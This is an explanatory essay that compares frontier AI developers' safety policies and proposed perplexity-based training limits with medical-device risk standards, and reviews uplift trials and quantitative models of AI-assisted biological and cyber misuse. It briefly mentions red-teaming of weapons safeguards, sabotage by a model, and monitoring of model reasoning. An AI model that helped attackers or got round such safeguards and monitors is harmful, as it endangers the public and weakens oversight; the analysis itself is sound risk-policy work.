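In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on October 6, almost three months early. The goal is concrete and has a deadline, but Anthropic set it and judged the result. The company calls the goals "not hard commitments", though it says it will try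 not to lower them just because it cannot meet them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its other stated reason is that the old rule gave staff an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could force the company to stop. Staff can report a danger more freely if such a finding no longer stops work automatically.

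One argument against the change is its timing. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold under the old policy. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The current policy has no such threshold. Anthropic thus relaxed its rule when its models were close to triggering it, something device makers try to prevent by setting their criteria in advance. A promise to pause also matters most when competitors are catching up and a pause would hurt the developer, and Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for withdrawing the promise.

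On the other hand, a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and outsiders who rely on it may fail to press for laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI values the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

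Like device makers, Anthropic keeps a record of changes to its criteria. Its board approves each new version, and the company publishes a log of what changed. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its own procedures, but will not judge whether the criteria are strict enough or the risks acceptable.

Anthropic made explicit in April that it can still pause whenever it chooses. On November 30 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

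### When competitors do not match the safeguards

All three companies have left themselves room to do less if competitors lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI's version 2 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without such safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and has written that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Even Anthropic noted, in a footnote to its old policy, that it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

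These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The argument is strongest for misuse by outsiders, since a criminal who can download an equally capable model without safeguards gains little by breaking the safeguards on another. It is much weaker for sabotage by the model itself, because a competitor's failure to monitor its systems doesn't make Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems safer. The clauses could also lead to a downward spiral in which one company relaxes its safeguards, a competitor cites this to relax its own, and each can truthfully say that it added only a little risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the other developer slows this spiral but doesn't stop it.

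A pump maker could not justify a missing alarm by pointing out that a competitor's pump lacks one too, because a patient is connected to one pump and bears that pump's risks. The 510(k) route does compare a new pump with an older one, but the FDA judges the comparison.

Anthropic now lists the competitive situations in which it will be strict. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor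 adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for changing the policy. It says that it would also strongly consider pausing in cases that neither promise covers, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

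### The EU Code of Practice

The closest AI counterpart to ISO 14971 is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The chapter covers what the AI Act calls systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories must always consider four of these risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

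The developer has to define tiers in advance for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, though they may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has already reached. The developer also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether all the systemic risks together are acceptable.

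The developer must then leave a safety margin. If it believes that serious danger begins when novices can complete 60% of a laboratory procedure with the model's help, it might act at 40%. Under the Code, the margin has to allow for the possibility that the model could become more capable after the assessment, that the tests could have missed some of what it can do, and that attackers could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a fixed margin for gains in capability, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. The Code lets the developer choose the size but requires it to justify the choice.

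Finally, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable given the tiers and the margin, a step called the acceptance determination. It may proceed with development, release or use only if they are. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks.

The Code follows the device sequence closely. It includes a judgment of all the risks together, which frontier developers tend to skip. Like ISO, it does not set the acceptable level of risk. It is weaker than ISO in one respect, because a developer can define its tiers entirely by capabilities and never state how much harm it accepts. A device maker that did the same would limit the flow rate without deciding how many patients an overdose may injure. The Code also relies more on the developer's own word, since no notified body checks the tiers before release.

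The Code nevertheless requires more of Anthropic than the company's own policy does. The policy lets Anthropic fall short of its industry recommendations and continue if it explains why, whereas the Code requires it to find the risks acceptable before continuing. Anthropic writes that it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

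The companies' main reason for hedging their promises is competition, so the natural remedy is a limit that applies to all of them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing it down. It proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI systems from entirely taking over the work of improving AI. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves and suggested a way to measure them.

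The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model works through the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Testers look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that did come next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

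and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always guessing between two equally likely tokens. Better models score lower.

OpenAI's chief scientist set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for such a limit, because a capability threshold works only for dangers that someone has thought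 of. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each limit. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

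Where developers set the first limit matters a great deal at the current pace. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A developer would reach a limit 0.1 below its current score in less than eight months at the new rate, compared with about four and a half years at the old one.

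Developers would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if one model treats a word as a single token and has a loss of 1.4 on it, a model that predicts the word equally well but splits it into two tokens has an average loss of 0.7 per token. Developers could correct for this by dividing each model's total loss on the same test text by the number of characters. That text would have to stay out of every company's training data, since models predict text much better if they were trained on it.

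Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and would have an incentive to do so.

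## From a test score to an estimate of risk

Perplexity and capability scores describe a model, but the harm from releasing it also depends on the people who misuse it and on their victims. Medical device makers deal with a similar gap between a fault in a device and an injury to a patient.

### P1 and P2

Device makers often split the probability of harm in two. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. The probability of harm is then

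*P* = P1 × P2.

In the morphine pump example, the engineers estimated that uncontrolled flow would kill two patients in every 100,000 infusions. They could have reached that figure as follows, again with invented numbers. In one of every 50 infusions, someone takes the tube out of the pump while the patient is still connected to it. One time in 20, that person forgets to close the tube by hand first, and the morphine runs in freely. P1 is therefore 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. If 2% of the patients in this situation die, P2 is 0.02 and *P* is two in 100,000.

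With the split, the engineers can see what each safeguard would change. An automatic clamp lowers P1. If it fails to shut one time in 40, P1 falls to one in 40,000 and *P* to five in 10 million. A monitor that sounds when the patient's breathing slows lowers P2, because it gives a nurse time to inject an antidote, but it doesn't affect P1. Each kind of harm has its own P2, as with the burn and the fatal shock from the live wire.

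Engineers can multiply the probabilities like this only if the steps are independent, or if they estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. A nurse in a hurry is more likely to pull the tube out early and also more likely to forget to close it. If people who pull it out early forget one time in five instead of one in 20, four times as many patients die as the engineers calculated.

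The numbers can come from simulations, experiments, expert judgment or records of similar devices. ISO advises makers to back up expert judgment with at least one of the other methods wherever possible.

### When nobody knows the probability

When a maker can estimate only one of P1 and P2, ISO lets it set the other to 1. Suppose the pump will deliver a new drug and nobody knows how many patients would survive an overdose. With the clamp in place, P1 is one in 40,000, so the maker assumes one death in every 40,000 infusions. That risk is unacceptable under the maker's criteria, so it has to improve the clamp. If P1 were one in a billion, the risk would be tiny even if every overdose were fatal. When P1 is between these two values, the assumption is less useful because the decision depends on P2, which is unknown.

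If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the maker judges the risk by severity alone. It then tries to prevent the hazardous situation entirely or stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it tries to make the harm less severe.

Software failure falls under this rule because software does not wear out as a valve does. A programming error causes a failure every time, and only when, a particular combination of inputs occurs. That combination might never come up in testing but come up every day in one hospital. ISO notes that experts have not agreed on a way to estimate the probability of such faults. It advises makers to concentrate on preventing them, with stricter development methods where a failure would do more damage. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for device software, makers classify software by the injury it could cause, assuming that it will fail. They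 don't have to assume that the failure will injure the patient, since a ventilator, for example, may have a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure whatever its software does.

When data are poor, ISO prefers a qualitative expert judgment to a highly uncertain number. An example of such a judgment is "not likely to occur during the lifetime of the medical device".

### Exploitability instead of probability

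Attackers also make risk harder to estimate because, unlike a faulty valve, they can choose when to strike. They can wait until a ward is short of staff, attack thousands of pumps at once and sell the method to others. Ten years without an incident are a poor guide to the next year's risk if somebody has just published a working attack.

Device makers therefore handle security somewhat differently from other risks. TIR57, a technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, describes a separate process for security risks that runs alongside the safety process. Security engineers look for vulnerabilities and tell the safety engineers about any that could injure patients. In its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, reissued in 2026, the FDA says that makers cannot work out the likelihood of an attack from historical data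 or modelling. It asks them to assess exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could use a vulnerability.

Suppose a pump accepts commands over the hospital network without a password. An attacker needs little skill and no physical access, so exploitability is high. Exploitability is much lower if the attacker has to open the casing and attach a special cable. Neither rating depends on how many people want to attack pumps. Some of the usual evidence, such as whether attack software is already circulating, does not exist before a product goes on sale. The FDA then lets makers either assume the worst or justify a lower rating.

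People who misuse AI also choose when to act, learn from failed attempts and share what works. Developers already use something close to an exploitability rating for this kind of misuse. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for instance, is based on how much a model could help someone with basic technical training, and includes no estimate of how many such people would try.

But exploitability is a weaker basis for releasing a model than for repairing a pump. The pump maker mainly has to decide whether to fix a flaw, and it can usually add a password without making the pump less useful to patients. An AI developer often can't remove a dangerous ability without making the model less useful, because defenders use the same skill as attackers to find flaws in software. The developer therefore needs some idea of how large the risk is. If it assumes that an attack will happen and judges only by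 severity, a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 1% gets the same rating as one that triples it.

The choice also depends on the crime. Ransomware attacks happen often enough for police and insurers to count them, so a yearly rate is useful. Large biological attacks are so rare that the past rate is nearly useless, so the security engineers' approach fits better. Even then, researchers can measure how often people fail at the many steps an attacker must complete outside the model, such as laboratory work.

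### A worked example: from score to harm

For misuse, the chain from a score to harm has four links. The model gets a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. The model makes its users more likely to succeed at a harmful task, an effect called uplift. Some number of people attempt the task each year, and each success does some amount of damage.

Let *N* be the number of attempts a year, *p*₀ the share that succeed without the model, and *p*₁ the share that succeed with it. The number of extra successes a year is

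*N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

*N* takes the place of P1 in the device formula, though it is a yearly count instead of a probability, and the success rate takes the place of P2. The table applies the formula to ransomware attacks on small firms, using invented inputs. The low and high columns show values that reasonable experts might defend.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*N*) | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
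| Success rate without the model (*p*₀) | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Success rate with the model (*p*₁) | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Extra successes a year | 3 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Extra damage a year | $150,000 | $20 million | $2.4 billion |

No input varies by more than a factor of five above or below its middle value, yet the highest answer is 16,000 times the lowest. The realistic range is narrower, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Suppose each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and an overestimate by any given factor is as likely as an underestimate by the same factor. The extra damage then has a 90% chance of lying between about $1.5 million and $230 million, which is still about a 150-fold range.

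The hacking score is mainly evidence about *p*₁. If a new model scores 70% where the last one scored 60%, *p*₁ has probably gone up, but the score alone doesn't show by how much.

The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model makes ransomware look easy enough to attract newcomers, and attempts rise from 10,000 to 15,000, successes rise from 200 to 450, an increase of 250 instead of 100. A model might also help criminals attack larger firms, which would raise the damage per success. However, competitors' models may already have raised *p*₀, which would make the uplift smaller.

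When catastrophes are rare, developers can't correct their risk estimates from experience quickly enough to help. Suppose one group attempts a biological attack every two years, and a developer estimates that its model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% per attempt. That would mean one extra successful attack every 500 years, on average. If the model actually raises the chance to 5%, there would be one about every 40 years. The developer could watch for a decade without learning which figure was right.

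### Do high scores mean real help?

Researchers can directly test the link between benchmark scores and uplift. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). But it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do anything new in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble steps in making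 a virus. Their only instructions were the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet group's rate as exact, this interval runs from about five fewer completions per 100 novices with AI to about 11 more.

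The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer therefore can't cite the trial as proof that the models gave no help.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. In an analysis not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners with those models. It is weaker evidence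 about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case.

Beginners gain much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on a set of biology benchmarks, though the novices with AI still did worse than the models alone. A developer that relied on a benchmark, or even on a trial of people answering benchmark questions, would have expected far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

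One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing a job and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. The researchers examined transcripts and notebooks from one task, which began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly. Only 29 of them had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

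This affects how long a developer can rely on the trial. Lack of practical skill will probably remain a barrier for some time, but planning errors can disappear with the next model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Although the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, it is poor evidence about the models developers were considering for release in late 2026.

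A later hacking trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), had a similar outcome. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave AI to half of 157 participants. Most of the differences in full-attack completion rates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training.

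The novices gained most on the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues think this reflects a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If criminals respond in the same way, AI may increase the number of attempts more than the share that succeed, and a trial that measures only completed attacks would miss much of the risk.

Automated AI research needs a different calculation, because there are no attackers to count. The relevant quantity is how much AI speeds up the research. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, the result measures what the newer model adds over the older one, which is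 close to what a developer needs to know before a release. But the study covers only one task, and there is no agreed way to convert faster research into a probability of harm.

### From uplift to the chance of a catastrophe

Even with a precise measure of uplift, the remaining steps to an estimate of risk would depend on judgment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to make those judgments. They asked how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

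The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the group gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. Their median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. One would get the same figure by assuming that a third of the original risk came from people like the trial's novices and grew in proportion to their success, while the rest did not change (0.1% × 5 + 0.2% = 0.7%), though the forecasters may not have reasoned this way. A developer that assumed all of the risk rises in proportion to uplift would have estimated 1.5%.

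The forecasters had also predicted the results of the trial, and most overestimated how well the AI group would do. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group would complete the core tasks. The virologists had a median of 40%, about eight times the actual result. The superforecasters came closer, at 16%. After learning the result, the forecasters who took part in a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

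### Quantitative risk models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate the whole chain systematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) began with one link, using experts to convert scores on a hacking benchmark into the probability that an attacker would complete one step of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a French nonprofit, then extended the approach to full attacks.

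The modellers first choose scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. For each scenario, the modellers estimate four factors without AI: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given that the previous one succeeded. They then choose benchmarks relevant to each factor, and experts estimate how the factor would change if an AI model could solve benchmark problems of a given difficulty.

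Each expert gives a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer draws a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times across all the experts. This produces a spread of possible annual damage, as in the ransomware example, but the ranges come from people who study such attacks.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, the estimated damage was higher with the AI models available in 2025 than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios. A developer that measured only whether attacks succeed would therefore have missed part of the increase.

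Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate how much AI cuts the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) sort probabilities into broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, which makes the uncertainty harder to overlook.

One objection to these models is that their numbers are mostly expert guesses, and multiplying them can make them look like measurements. SaferAI's own study supports this objection. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one of the nine scenarios, for which each had to supply about 50 sets of estimates. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark problems. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number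 of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark problems got harder.

For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the scenario the human experts had also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

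ISO prefers a qualitative judgment to a highly uncertain number, but Murray and colleagues reply that a number can be proved wrong in a way that a word cannot. If a developer predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome fits. If it predicts ten times as much damage and the damage stays level, the prediction was wrong and someone has to find out why. Numbers also make disagreements visible. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may differ by a factor of 100 on the number of attackers without knowing it.

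The forecasts of the laboratory trial support both sides. Specialists' forecasts were badly wrong, but the trial could correct them because they were numerical. Few other parts of the chain can be tested this way. Murray and colleagues hope to check their models against future uplift trials and security companies' records, though they admit that AI and cybercrime are both changing so fast that it is hard to tell how much of any change in cybercrime is due to AI. They also warn that their method probably understates extreme losses and does not yet account for easier attacks attracting more attackers.

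The reply is strongest when developers use the models to compare risks and find the most important gaps in their knowledge, and weaker when they use a single total to justify a release. In the ransomware example, a company with a limit of $1 billion of extra damage a year could accept the risk, since nearly all of the range is well below that, but a company with a limit of $50 million could not tell whether the model met it. The biggest uncertainties in that example are the uplift and the damage per success, for each of which the high value is 20 times the low one. A trial that cut this ratio from 20 to four for uplift would cut the ratio for total damage from about 150 to about 70, whereas knowing *p*₀ exactly would only cut it to about 125.

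## Allowing for error in the score

A company that cannot tell whether its product meets a limit still has to decide whether to release it, so it needs both the limit and a rule for how much error to allow for. Regulators and manufacturers have worked out such a rule for artificial heart valves.

### The heart valve rule

The surgeon Albert Starr introduced the first successful artificial heart valve in 1960 and followed his patients for life. By the early 1990s, researchers had published enough records to show how often complications such as blood clots and bleeding normally occur. *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) recounts how these records became a standard. In 1993 the FDA proposed that makers test each new valve in a randomized trial. An industry association suggested comparing each new valve with the record of existing valves instead, and the FDA put that method into its 1994 guidance.

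The method relies on an objective performance criterion, the average rate of a complication among accepted valves. A new valve passed if its rate was significantly below twice the criterion. The researchers who first suggested the factor of two called it arbitrary, but makers needed some allowance. If the limit had been the criterion itself, a valve with exactly the average rate would have failed at least 95% of the time.

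Take a complication with a criterion of 1.2% a year, for which the FDA required 800 valve-years of follow-up (400 patients for two years each, for example). The limit is 2.4% a year, so a valve exactly at the limit would have 800 × 0.024 = 19.2 complications on average. It could have fewer by luck. If complications occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when the average is *m* is

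*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ *e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

With *m* = 19.2, the chance of 11 or fewer complications is 3.2%, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 5.6%. To keep the risk of passing such a valve below 5%, the FDA could accept at most 11. But an average valve, which exactly matches the criterion, has an expected 9.6 complications and would fail 26% of the time by having 12 or more. The FDA had aimed for 20%, but complications come in whole numbers, so it could not hit both targets exactly.

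Eleven complications in 800 valve-years is a rate of 1.4% a year. So a maker had to observe a rate of 1.4% or less before it could say that the true rate was below 2.4%. The gap between the two figures allows for sampling error.

ISO adopted the FDA's criteria in 2005 in ISO 5840, its standard for heart valves. Experts later revised the standard, lowering all the criteria and setting separate ones for aortic and mitral valves, but dropping the significance test. The current text, from 2021, appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Cardiovascular Implants* (2022). The observed rate now only has to be numerically below twice the criterion. The minimum is still 800 valve-years, or 400 in each position if the valve is meant for both. The table keeps the criterion at 1.2% to isolate the effect of dropping the test.

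| True complication rate per year | Average number in 800 valve-years | Chance of passing the 1994 rule (11 or fewer) | Chance of passing the current rule (19 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (half the criterion) | 4.8 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.2% (the criterion) | 9.6 | 74% | 99.8% |
| 2.4% (the limit) | 19.2 | 3% | 54% |
| 3.0% (above the limit) | 24 | 0.3% | 18% |

### Who pays for each kind of error

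If a bad valve passes, patients suffer the complications, while if a good one fails, the maker loses its investment and some patients miss out on a valve that would have suited them better. The 1994 rule protects patients from bad valves, but it also rejects a quarter of average ones. The current rule almost never rejects an average valve, but it passes more than half of those exactly at the limit.

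Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while more data reduces both. With 1,600 valve-years, a maker could record up to 28 complications and still show at the 5% level that its valve's complication rate was below the limit, and an average valve would fail the test only about 2% of the time. Collecting that much data requires a longer study, or more patients who receive a valve that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

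The usual error rates, 5% for false passes and 20% for false failures, are conventions and were not derived from the harm each error does. A developer could set its own cut-off by comparing those harms. If releasing a dangerous product is four times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold the product back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in five. If releasing it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is one in 100. A company that thinks its model could contribute to a catastrophe therefore has reason to be much stricter than 5%.

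A false pass for a frontier model mostly harms the public, including people who never use the model. A false failure leaves users without a useful tool, but much of the harm falls on the developer, through lost sales and lost ground to competitors. A developer that chooses its own cut-off therefore has a financial reason to guard mainly against false failures.

The FDA tries to keep such choices away from the company. In its guidance on clinical studies, it writes that an objective performance criterion usually requires mature technology and pooled data from all available studies, and that a single company typically cannot develop one. Very few device types have a validated criterion. Where the data are weaker, the FDA may accept a performance goal, a number it considers sufficient for comparison but weaker evidence than a criterion. It generally recommends against goals that come from the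 company. Capability thresholds for AI are weaker than either, because each developer wrote its own and the technology changes every few months.

There is some evidence that the valve rule worked. Grunkemeier reports that makers have withdrawn only one approved valve because of complications after surgery. That valve did not go through the test because the FDA approved it as a supplement to an earlier approval, but a later analysis showed that it would have failed. Grunkemeier does not name the valve, but the description fits St. Jude Medical's Silzone valve. According to The Gray Sheet's *St. Jude's AVERT Trial Data Induce Recall Of Silzone-Coated Heart Valve*, the company recalled it after a trial linked its coating to more leaks around the valve. The episode suggests that the test catches clearly bad valves. It doesn't help much in judging whether two is the right multiple, since the valves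 that passed might have done equally well under a looser rule.

### When a single event decides

The rule works poorly for rare complications. For animal-tissue valves in the aortic position, the 2015 edition of the standard implied a limit of 0.08% a year for clots that form on the valve itself. That limit equals 0.64 clots over 800 valve-years, so a valve fails if it has even one. A valve with the average rate, which is half the limit, would fail 27% of such studies, while a valve with five times the average rate would pass 20% of them. Even a study with no clots is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.37% a year, more than four times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.08%, a maker would need about 3,750 valve-years without a clot.

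Rösler, Lucchese and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis*, which examined the records of 903 patients at three Brazilian hospitals. One clot on an aortic valve produced a rate of 0.22%, well over the limit. The researchers disclosed it, called it an isolated case and concluded that the valve complied fully with the standard.

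They have a point, because one event is weak evidence that a valve is bad. The 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from under 0.01% to about 1.2% a year. But one event is equally weak evidence that the valve is good, and a limit does not bind a maker that can set aside a failing result after seeing it.

Regulators use judgment here too. In 2018 the FDA approved a mitral valve from Edwards Lifesciences after a study with only 82 mitral patients, plus data on the aortic version. According to Innolitics' *Edwards Pericardial Mitral Bioprosthesis, Model 11000M* (2018), bleeding exceeded the criterion, but the valve was not the cause. Such an explanation is more credible than a company calling something an "isolated case" if outsiders have classified the events by definitions written beforehand, as a committee did in the Edwards study.

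### No successes in 60 attempts

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators of AI models hope to see no successes. Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at a hacking task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the result can't rule out a true success rate of nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, *n* failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/*n*. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

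For some crimes, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is almost as useful as one that always succeeds, because an attacker who can run it 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. This applies when attempts take little time or money and a computer can tell which one worked, as is often true of hacking. It applies much less to biology, where one failed attempt can use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

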